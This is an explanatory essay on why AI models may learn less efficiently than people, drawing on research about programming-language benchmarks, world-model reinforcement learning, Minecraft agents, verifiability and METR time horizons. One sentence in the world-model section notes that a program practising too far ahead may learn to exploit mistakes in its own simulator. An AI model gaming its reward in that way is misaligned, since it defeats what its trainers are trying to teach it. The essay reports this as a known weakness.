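Other evidence points to a smaller role for data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that pretraining became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their tests on small models, the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain. They attribute most of the remainder to changes in method that help more as models get larger, which leaves a factor of only about three for data selection and everything else. However, they measured how well models predict text, and better data may help more with useful tasks than with text prediction.

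Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* distinguishes between more data, better data, and data on skills that were previously missing. Patel's claim about experts is mostly about missing skills, whereas improvements in pretraining data come largely from choosing and filtering web text more carefully, as Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, pointed out in a 2026 debate with Patel, *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Researchers can improve filtering by running experiments, without needing hundreds of lawyers. The pretraining result therefore gives little support to the claim about experts.

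Greenblatt also disputed that claim. He estimated that AI companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on computing as on data. He thinks practice tasks have improved mainly because researchers know better which ones to build and because AI now does much of the building. He said that going without the last two doublings of expert data would not have made a huge difference. Patel replied that oil is only about 1.5% of GDP but the economy would stop without it. That fairly answers the point about spending, but expert data could be indispensable without being the main source of recent progress.

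### One more programming language

Patel's key argument, which does not depend on how much of past progress came from data, is that an educated adult needs less than a pretrained model to learn one more skill. He says that educated people don't need 100 different professors to learn another programming language, but models do. He compares them at this stage because both have already had whatever head start they required. Comparisons that include the head start usually lead to a dispute about what to count. For example, Patel estimates that a frontier model trains on close to a million times as many words as a person encounters while growing up, and critics reply that this leaves out evolution and the senses.

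A reader of the essay objected on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that a model can learn a language from material in its prompt and by this measure needs much less data than a person. If so, Patel is describing one way of teaching a model and overlooking another that needs much less data.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) took 80 short programming problems that the top models could all solve in Python and tested models on them in five rarely used languages that are awkward by design. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which operate on a row of memory cells, and in Whitespace only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. The models had full documentation in the prompt, but the best result in any language was 11.2%, and no model solved any problem in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples raised scores by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

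This is weaker support for Patel than it first looked, because most programmers would also struggle with Brainfuck if they had only a manual and could not experiment. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, later gave the same problems in four of the languages to coding agents that could edit files, run programs without limit and reuse work from earlier problems. Both studies tested GPT-5.4.

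| Problems solved by GPT-5.4 | Manual only | Manual and up to five rounds of error messages | Agent with files and unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

The strongest agents often avoided writing the difficult languages themselves. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed with a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program written by hand, then passed by writing a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck. When Sharma and colleagues prohibited this approach, the number of Brainfuck problems solved fell from 64 to 27 for Opus and from 79 to 29 for GPT-5.4. Part of the agents' success therefore came from turning an unfamiliar task into a familiar one, so the scores overstate how well they had learned to write Brainfuck. The approach hardly counts against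 them, since a good programmer might well do the same.

Patel's example is therefore wrong for the best agents, at least on short problems. They needed a manual and a way to run code rather than 100 professors. The languages were not entirely new to them, but GitHub had only about 2,000 public Brainfuck projects, compared with more than 680,000 in Python. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026), an agent also learned Cangjie, a new programming language, by exploring the documentation and testing programs. It did better than models that had received further training on the language.

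The weaker agents fit the pessimistic view much better. Kimi K2.5 scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing problems in real Python projects, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 78.2%. On the unfamiliar languages, Kimi averaged 11.3% and GPT-5.4 99.7%. This resembles Sutskever's example of two students who had similar results on a familiar test but differed greatly in what they could do next.

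The weaker agents were also hard to teach through written explanations. Sharma and colleagues gave some of them an explanation of the strategy that had worked for the strongest agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems both with and without the explanation. When they also gave it working Python tools for building generators, it solved 64. A junior programmer might also have trouble turning the advice into working code, but would probably benefit from it somewhat.

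Programming is an unusually favourable case, because companies train models on it heavily and an agent can immediately check whether its code works. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from a prompt more broadly. Experts wrote 500 sets of material, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a new product, and 1,899 tasks that depended on them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks. Without the material, a model solved less than 1%, so the models were learning something from it. They did worst when they had to discover a rule from data or work within a simulated environment, solving 11.8% of these tasks on average.

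Each task has nearly 17 marking criteria, so a model that met each one independently 92% of the time would meet all of them on only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 is also well behind the current models. But the weakness was not easy to remove. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) reports that twelve methods of helping models use the material gave only limited gains over putting it all in the prompt.

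In-context learning also has limits that training does not. Greenblatt estimates that a model can learn as much about a large codebase in an hour as a person does in perhaps a few weeks, but that its understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. What the model learns stays in its prompt or notes and does not change its weights. Patel's argument is therefore more convincing for deep and lasting expertise than for getting started with a new programming language.

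### What the view predicts

Sutskever predicted in the interview that current methods would "go some distance and then peter out". He thought a system that could learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away. Within days he softened the first prediction, clarifying that scaling would keep bringing improvements without stalling, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

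A year later, progress has clearly not petered out. A model has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, although people who hold this view would expect the fastest progress in mathematics, because a program can check the proofs. The softened prediction is hard to refute, since a model could get a perfect score on any particular test and still lack something important.

Patel made a more definite bet in June 2026, that demand for human software engineers would be higher in 2028. But the bet is a poor test of how well models learn. Demand could rise simply because AI makes each engineer more productive, which is largely why Patel expects it to.

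Patel has since changed his mind about the pace of progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. He still says, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. But he now thinks they can do more without those abilities. He expects models to match the best human AI researchers within a few years at most, and then to speed up the development of better models enormously.

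Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, is more doubtful in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years, which he thinks will make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". People who agree that models learn poorly can therefore disagree completely about what will happen by 2030.

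The claim about learning is easier to test than these forecasts. If it is right, a model should improve a lot at a new kind of work when a company trains it for that work, and only a little otherwise. The cost of adding a skill should also stay high, even for a model that already has many. The claim would be much less plausible if a model could learn an unfamiliar profession from what a new employee gets, such as manuals, a few examples and several months of correction, and retain what it learned.

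Greenblatt has suggested a more direct test of Patel's claim about experts. One model would go through the later stages of training with the best current methods but very little help from human experts, and another would do so with the methods of 2024 and a great deal of expert data. Patel's account implies that the lack of expert help should hold the first model back badly, but Greenblatt expects it to do quite well.

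## The view that most of the learning gap comes from unequal comparisons

Patel compares models with educated adults so that both sides have already had their head start. Samuel Knoche, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, thinks most discussions of a learning gap don't do this. In a 2026 essay, *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, he objects that people compare an adult who already knows about roads, brakes and pedestrians with a network whose weights start as random numbers. He argues that teenagers spend nearly two decades learning how the world works, and that 30 hours of driving lessons only adjust what they already know.

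Earlier experience can greatly reduce the data a learner needs, because it leaves fewer possibilities to rule out. If a learner has to find the one correct rule among a million equally likely ones, and each observation rules out half of those that remain, it needs 20 observations. A learner whose earlier experience has already narrowed the field to eight rules needs only three. Someone who didn't know about that experience would think the second learner had a far better method, although both use the same one.

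Knoche doesn't think unequal comparisons explain the whole gap. He attributes the rest to methods that language-model developers have not yet adopted, to models being much smaller than brains, and to text being so abundant that companies have had little reason to use it efficiently. He believes researchers know roughly how to close most of the gap, but that most of the methods would take more computing power.

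### A video game without the familiar cues

Much of the evidence about prior knowledge comes from an experiment that kept people from using it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing the layout, the rules or the shortest route. For each version they recruited 120 people online, none of whom played more than once. They told the players to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible, but didn't tell them the goal.

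| What the players saw | Average minutes | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
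| All the cues about objects hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When both were plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. With every cue hidden, players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many players quit that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. Those who quit were probably doing worse than those who stayed, so the 20-minute average may well be too low.

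To check whether the redrawn games might simply have been harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what objects meant, where they were or which surfaces could bear weight made no significant difference to the program. But the program took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its vision network has a built-in tendency to treat similar patterns the same way.

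The experiment leaves little doubt that people rely heavily on what they already know, but it is less clear how much of the gap this explains. In the simplest game that Dubey and colleagues tried, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million. When they redrew the game to disguise the objects, people needed 6,500 and the program needed about as many as before. The human advantage fell from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold, which is still very large.

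Those players still had a great deal of other knowledge, such as that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version that hid the objects, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They found it extremely hard to play themselves, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times. No experiment can return an adult to the state of an untrained network, so this method can show that prior knowledge matters but cannot measure its full effect.

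Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game before they found the rewards hidden in the empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### How a learned simulator multiplies practice

Part of the remaining gap may exist because people can practise in their imagination. Someone who has nearly fallen off a ladder can think through what would have happened without climbing it again. In *model-based reinforcement learning*, a program similarly learns to predict the consequences of its actions and then practises on those predictions.

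Suppose a program has to learn to steer a toy car around a track. It first drives badly for ten minutes. Ten times a second, it records the camera view, its steering command, the next camera view and whether the car is still on the track, which gives 6,000 records. A network then learns from these records to predict the next view, and any reward, from the current view and the steering command. Researchers call this network a *world model*.

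The program can now practise without driving the car. It picks one of the recorded moments and chooses a command, and the world model predicts the result. The program then chooses another command from the predicted result, and continues for perhaps 15 moves. If it does this 100 times from each recorded moment, it gets 9 million moves of practice from 6,000 real ones.

To learn from an imagined drive, the program must know whether it went well. It uses a value function, the kind of running estimate that Sutskever considers important in people. In a simple version, the return R at each step is the immediate reward r plus a slightly reduced share of what follows:

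R(now) = r + γ × R(next)

The number γ is just below 1, and at the last imagined step the value function's estimate replaces the rewards still to come. If three moves bring no reward but reach a position worth 10, and γ is 0.9, the return at the start is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. If the value function's estimate at the start was only 6, the moves turned out better than estimated, and training makes them more likely. The improved program then drives the real car, reaches new bends and records them, and the recordings improve the world model.

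The method's weakness is that errors accumulate. A world model that gets each step right 99% of the time will get 15 steps in a row right about 86% of the time, but 100 in a row only about 37% of the time. A program that practises too many steps ahead may learn to exploit mistakes in its own simulator.

### Two hours of Atari

*EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a program of this kind on 26 Atari games, with a limit of about two hours of play on each. The program also uses its world model to choose moves. Before acting, it predicts where several candidate moves would lead, drops the less promising ones and looks further ahead along the rest. Between games, it goes back over old records with its latest world model, so it can still learn from early games it played badly.

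Scores for these programs usually set random play at 0% and a human tester's play at 100%. EfficientZero V2 averaged 243%, with a median of 129%. According to *EfficientZero*, an explainer of the program's first version, the human testers also had about two hours of practice on each game. Practice time was therefore roughly equal, although the people also had a lifetime of experience that the program lacked.

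| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Share of the human gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 1,383% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |

The average overstates how well the program did across the games, because about half of it comes from just three (Breakout, Demon Attack and Asterix). The program beat the human score in only 15 of the 26 games. It did best where quick reactions earn frequent points. In Private Eye, where the player has to search a town for clues and rewards are rare, it did hardly better than random play.

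A world model can't help much there, because it can only simulate things like those it has recorded. If the program never finds a clue, its simulated games won't contain one. A person looks at the screen and guesses what is worth investigating, using the kind of knowledge that Dubey and colleagues took away from their players. Knoche suggests that built-in curiosity may also help people explore. He points to Agent57, a program that gave itself rewards for finding something new and beat the human baseline on all 57 games of a larger Atari set, though with far more than two hours of practice.

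Still, on more than half of these games, a network with no prior experience of anything learned more in two hours than a person did. This counts against the view that networks always learn more slowly than people.

### Minecraft from recordings

Minecraft, a building and exploration game set in a new random world each time, is a harder test. To find a diamond, a player must gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) presents DreamerV3, the first program to do this from scratch without learning from human players. Every copy found diamonds within 100 million steps, which is about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. This comparison is unequal too, because the 20 minutes leaves out the time those players spent learning the game.

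Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the game during training. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes how it was trained in three phases on 2,541 hours of recorded play. The agent first learned to predict the video from the players' mouse and keyboard actions. It then learned to copy what players did while working towards each of 20 tasks, and to predict whether they would succeed. Finally, it practised those tasks inside its own world model, with a penalty for straying too far from the behaviour it had copied.

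In 1,000 hour-long Minecraft games in new worlds, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games, made an iron one in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. Hafner and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on a huge amount of text and images, to copy the same players. It made an iron pickaxe in 11% of its games. Imagined practice helped most with the hardest steps, where there was presumably most to gain over copying.

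Dreamer 4 needed considerable help to get diamonds. It was given the intermediate goals in the right order, and it learned from 2,541 hours of play by people who knew the game. That is more than 100 days of non-stop play, surely far more than a new player needs. Its world model also uses only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. This result shows that a program can get beyond imitation without live practice, but not that it learns as efficiently as a person.

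A less publicised result from Hafner and colleagues bears more directly on Knoche's argument. When they removed the mouse and keyboard records from all but 100 hours of the video, the world model still gained most of its ability to predict what an action would do. On two measures of image accuracy, it got 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the records. In another test, the training data included controls only for the game's ordinary landscape, yet the model got 76% and 80% of the improvement in two strange-looking regions for which it had video but no controls. The teenager's situation is somewhat similar, since someone who has learned how the world behaves from years of watching needs only a short time at the wheel to learn what the controls do. But the Minecraft videos all show the same game from the player's own viewpoint, whereas a teenager has spent most of those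 years doing things other than driving.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at Astera who studies the brain's algorithms, doubts that imagined practice should count as sample efficiency when programs are compared with people. AlphaZero, for example, is a program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If later work showed that only 100 of those games had to be real and the rest could be imagined, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how the program learns. A person playing chess in their head takes in little else, so imagined games use up some of their limited lifetime, whereas a computer can add such games almost without limit.

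This is a fair objection to calling EfficientZero V2 a human-like learner. It matters less to a company with plenty of processors but only one expensive robot, because real trials are its scarce resource.

### Why language models mostly lack a simulator

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does not use a world model, so the language model practises only on actual problems. Knoche thinks developers have had little reason to change this because they have concentrated on mathematics and code. Running software tests is usually cheaper than training a network to predict their results, and the network's predictions can be wrong.

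Some developers do use simulated practice. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, used simulated users to train its Kimi K2 model, and Google has had a medical model practise on simulated conversations. A language model also learns a good deal about cause and effect from text, and it can reason in writing about an action's consequences before taking it. But its knowledge of the world is hard to separate from its habits of response, so developers cannot easily run that knowledge as a simulator and generate reliable practice from it.

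The lack of a simulator matters most for work where each real trial is slow or expensive, such as negotiating a contract or running a shop for a year. Simulators for this work are also the hardest to build, because they would have to predict how customers, suppliers and rivals react over thousands of steps. Nobody has yet demonstrated a world model nearly as broad as a language model. Knoche regards this mostly as a problem of scale and engineering. The Minecraft results give that view some support, but they come from a game with fixed rules, which is very different from a business.

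### Getting more from the same text

When data is scarce, developers can also train on it more than once. Knoche notes that training on the same text up to four times reduces prediction error almost as much as using four times as much new text. Companies have usually preferred new text because they had plenty of it and it made better use of their computers.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, gets more from a fixed collection of documents by looking for connections between them. It finds pairs on related subjects, such as a news report about a collapsed bridge and a lecture on metal fatigue. A model then learns to write one document in each pair from the other, which requires it to infer what they have in common. It then uses the whole collection to write new documents, which are added to the training data for a new model. According to Knoche,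 models with 3 and 6 billion weights gained up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text.

The method requires searching the collection, training an extra model and writing a great many documents before the main training starts. Knoche expects most future gains in sample efficiency to come in the same way, from companies using more computation. He gives one exception, a 2026 study in which Lee and colleagues trained a model on about 160 million tokens of shifting grid patterns, each produced by a hidden rule, before giving it any language. The model then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast, and it did better than a model whose extra training was on 1.6 billion tokens of web text.

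This would be remarkable if it held generally, because the patterns take almost no resources to generate and contain no facts, but a later test was less encouraging. Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, trained small models first on artificial grammars, simpler grid patterns, piano music, protein sequences or random numbers, and then on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these reached the usual prediction error with about 60% as many tokens, counting those from the first stage. But their scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge did not reliably improve, and a first stage of English Wikipedia beat all the substitutes by a wide margin.

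Veitsman and colleagues used different patterns from Lee's team, so their result doesn't refute the earlier one. It is still a reason to be careful with Knoche's evidence on synthetic data, because lower prediction error is a good sign but not the same as greater skill.

### Gwern's diagnosis: too small, and too good at memorising

The essayist Gwern agrees with Knoche about narrow comparisons but thinks a large gap still needs explaining. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* lists cases where networks learn about as efficiently as brains when the conditions are similar. In one, researchers raise chicks in virtual reality and compare what the chicks learn to see with what a network learns. Yet frontier models train on vastly more text than any person reads and still make baffling mistakes.

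Knoche suggests that what children take in through their senses makes up much of the difference in data between them and language models. Gwern finds this unconvincing because what people see is extremely repetitive, and because blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability. Byrnes makes much the same point about people who are both deaf and blind.

Gwern's explanation is that today's networks memorise too well. If a network can reduce its errors by storing facts and shortcuts, it will, and training then puts little pressure on it to learn the general rule behind them. People, by contrast, forget most of what they read but often remember the idea.

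This builds on a phenomenon called *grokking*. In the original experiment, a small network memorised every training example of an arithmetic problem but got almost all new examples wrong. When the researchers kept training it long after it had stopped making errors on the training examples, it sometimes replaced the memorised answers with a general method and began to get new examples right.

Gwern proposes bringing this about deliberately. Developers would build a network with more than 10 trillion weights, possibly 100 trillion, and train it on only about 100 million carefully chosen words, or at least 100,000 weights per word. Occasionally they would greatly increase the size of each adjustment to the weights to "catapult" the network out of solutions that rely on memory, then reduce it so the network could settle into a better one.

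Such a model would know fewer facts and might do worse on ordinary tests for most of its training. The idea is therefore hard to test, because a disappointing result could always mean that the training was too short. Gwern suggests a cheaper test, in which researchers would train small models on arithmetic and measure progress only on the hardest 0.1% of problems. If the method works, performance on those problems should improve faster as training continues, and the weights should contain a recognisable procedure for arithmetic.

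The proposal is still openly speculative. Much of the case for it rests on analogies, such as childhood forgetting and savants who remember whole books but struggle to explain a proverb. Some of the evidence is also dated, such as arithmetic errors from the time of GPT-4. But Gwern offers a single cause for both weaknesses, which Knoche's essay largely does not. If memorising crowds out general rules, a model will need too many examples and also fail on unfamiliar ones.

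### Thirty hours of driving lessons

In his main reply to Knoche, Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with the enormous amount of driving data that self-driving companies collect, since the teenager also has a lifetime of other experience. He therefore imagines a machine that spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, playing Minecraft, watching videos and reading books, and then gets 30 hours of driving with a little instruction. Byrnes says no known general learning algorithm could then drive as well as a person. If one could, he thinks somebody would already have used it, because that would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

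This is a much better comparison than the usual one, and appealing to prior knowledge alone does not rebut it. However, it is a thought experiment that nobody has run at full scale. Companies might have avoided it because of the cost, or because the resulting network would not fit in a car.

Knoche's answer relies partly on that last point. He thinks there is about a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person. But it would need more than 1,000 times the memory of a current Tesla's computer, and about two years of varied driving experience.

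Even at two hours of driving a day, two years comes to 1,460 hours, nearly 50 times the teenager's 30 hours. If Knoche means continuous driving, it is nearly 600 times as much. His own estimate therefore leaves a substantial gap even after correcting for the unfair part of the comparison. He also agrees that researchers still lack some ideas about how to train a world model whose knowledge carries over to new situations, and these are quite close to what Sutskever says is missing.

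They disagree more about how big the missing piece is. Knoche expects familiar methods, more computing power and a few new ideas to be enough. Byrnes expects a different kind of algorithm, so efficient that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI from scratch. Knoche thinks this estimate is too optimistic by a factor of at least 1,000. Byrnes replies that he based his figure mainly on an estimate of how much computation the brain does, so shrinking the gap in sample efficiency would not change it much.

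Knoche also thinks the gap could remain without protecting many jobs. Even if models always needed 100 times as much data as people, a company would have to train a model only once for each kind of work, and could then run as many copies as its computers could handle. People would keep an advantage mainly where the work changed faster than companies could afford to retrain their models.

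## The view that checkable work matters more than the learning gap

Sutskever, Patel and Knoche base their arguments on how models learn. Other researchers mostly accept that models do poorly outside what they have practised, but think it is more useful to ask how easily someone can tell good results from bad ones in a given job. Where checking is easy, a model can practise for as long as a company will pay for it, and can later correct its own mistakes on the job, so it may not matter much that it learned slowly.

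### Karpathy on what laboratories can check and choose to include

In *Verifiability*, a short post from November 2025, Karpathy compares AI with the computers of the 1980s. The best predictor of whether a computer would take over a job in the 1980s was whether someone could specify the work as a fixed procedure, as with typing or bookkeeping. Karpathy thinks the best predictor now is whether a program can verify the result, because that lets a model practise. To practise, the model must be able to start again after each attempt, make a great many attempts, and get an automatic score for each one.

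Chess meets all these conditions, but negotiating a merger meets none of them, since nobody can return to the opening offer, each attempt takes months, and the parties may not know for years whether the price was right. Karpathy says that skill at unverifiable work has to come from imitation or generalisation, "fingers crossed". His account assumes that generalisation is weak, because if practice at mathematics made a model much better at business strategy, it would hardly matter that a program can check only the mathematics.

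By April 2026, Karpathy had added a second condition to his explanation of jaggedness. In *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he attributes it to a combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". Companies build more practice tasks for valuable work such as programming, and he suspects that many checkable tasks exist that no company has pursued.

Karpathy's example is chess, which models got much better at between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some people took this as a sign of general progress. Karpathy, speaking from memory and without figures, attributes it to someone at OpenAI deciding to add a large amount of chess data to the pretraining text. The example supports only the part of his account about training data. Chess was just as easy to check before the data was added, and a model that reads recorded games is imitating them, not practising for a score. Patel could use the same example as evidence that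 models improve one skill at a time, as companies add the data.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all focused on programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up in the same way on WeirdML V2, where models work without external tools, although Epoch AI had little earlier data for comparison. These results fit Karpathy's account, but they don't show which of his two conditions matters more, because programming and mathematics are also the subjects that companies have worked on hardest.

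Karpathy says almost anything can be made verifiable to some extent, and suggests that a panel of models could judge writing. Software, though, is less checkable than it looks. An agent helping him with an app called MenuGen credited customers' purchases by matching the email address on the payment to the one on the login. Customers who used a different address for each might not have received what they paid for, but a test that assumed one address per customer would have passed.

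### Greenblatt's three classes of task

Ryan Greenblatt, who disputed Patel's claim about expert data, developed the idea further in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, April 2026; "SWE" means software engineering). He distinguishes checks that a company can run during training from checks that the model can run itself while it works. This distinction gives three classes of task, shown here with an example of each.

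| Class of task | Can the company check it in training? | Can the model check it while working? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and cheap to check | Yes | Yes | Making one program reproduce another's output |
| Checkable in training only | Yes | Not easily | Predicting the result of an experiment that only the trainer knows |
| Harder to check | With difficulty | With difficulty | Choosing a new direction for research |

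When work is easy to check, a company can reward successful attempts during training and compare whole training methods by the scores they produce. Easy checking also lets the model, once in use, keep working on a problem and test whether each change has helped.

Greenblatt has the impression that models are much better at the first class than the second, and that the difference between the second and third is smaller. This is surprising because tasks in the second class already have the full benefit in training. If he is right, most of the advantage comes from checks the model can run while it works, and less from the practice that Karpathy emphasises. But companies may have trained models much more heavily on the first class, which would produce the same pattern.

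Greenblatt treats the need for new ideas as a separate matter. His largest claims apply only to software that is easy to check and needs no ideas beyond those already on the internet.

### Writing tests and working against them

Suppose an agent has to replace a program that converts documents between formats. It collects 1,000 documents, runs the old program on them and saves the results. The first version of its new program matches the saved results for 400 documents. The agent looks at one of the failures, finds that the dates are in the wrong order, fixes this and runs all 1,000 again. Now 430 match. If its next change reduces the number to 390, the agent undoes it. It can repeat this process for days.

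An agent working like this can succeed despite a fair amount of bad judgement. It may misunderstand the old program or spend hours on something unimportant, but the next test run will usually expose a mistake before it ruins the project. The tests may be poor, so Greenblatt suggests having several models write them separately, or having the agent improve them as it goes. He says the method works best when small repairs steadily improve the program, each failure shows what needs fixing, and good tests are fairly easy to write and run. It works less well for software that coordinates many simultaneous operations or depends on a difficult algorithm.

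An agent that repairs its own mistakes can finish much longer tasks. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in each hour's worth of work, and a single unrepaired mistake makes the task fail. If it repairs none, its chance of finishing falls to 50% after about 69 hours, because 0.99⁶⁹ is about 0.5. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of hours contain an unrepaired one, and its chance falls to 50% after about 690 hours. If it repairs 99 out of 100, the figure is about 6,900 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for a person.

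An agent that repaired every mistake could in principle finish a task of any length. Greenblatt therefore expects each doubling of task length to be easier than the last, and thinks this has already begun for software that is easy to check. The arithmetic is optimistic because it ignores repair time and assumes every mistake is equally likely to be found. An agent may never find a mistake like the one in MenuGen if no test covers it.

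### What a time horizon measures

Greenblatt expresses his estimate as a time horizon, a measure devised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an agent try each task six times and fits a curve relating its success to the length of the task. One way to write the curve is:

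p = 1 / (1 + (t / H)ᵏ)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, H is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which p is one half), and k determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If H is 12 hours and k is 1, the agent has an 80% chance on a three-hour task, a 90% chance on an 80-minute one and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one. The horizon describes the task's difficulty rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

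| Model | Date of METR's figure | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a working week |

The longer horizons are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it added much longer tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The 40-hour figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026),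 which credits the technology news site The Information and reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra were released seven months apart, so going from 12 hours to 40 would mean doubling about every four months. That is close to the reported rate, although METR changed its tasks between the two measurements.

The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual differences between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, so a 40-hour horizon could become 17 hours or 92.

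METR's update also included work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But models are improving at this kind of work too. A year ago METR rated them "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, and it now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

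### Twenty times longer, but only half the time

Greenblatt had expected the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thinks it is about 20 times as long, and that well over 100 times is plausible. METR's figure from February 2026 was 12 hours, so four times as long would be 48 hours, a little over a working week, and 20 times as long would be 240 hours, or six working weeks. Greenblatt's own estimate for March ranged from a month to several years.

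Greenblatt estimated this factor from demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself and his own software trials, in which agents did months of useful work. He didn't measure it on a set of tasks chosen in advance. People are also more likely to publicise successful demonstrations, so the true factor could be smaller.

METR's tasks also have clear success criteria and automatic scoring, but an agent can't necessarily use the scoring program while it works. Greenblatt also says that these tasks are harder to complete through gradual improvement, and that many of those still unsolved aren't typical software work. He thinks better supporting software would help agents somewhat on METR's tasks but would not close most of the gap.

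A factor of 20 does not correspond to a fixed increase in ability, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

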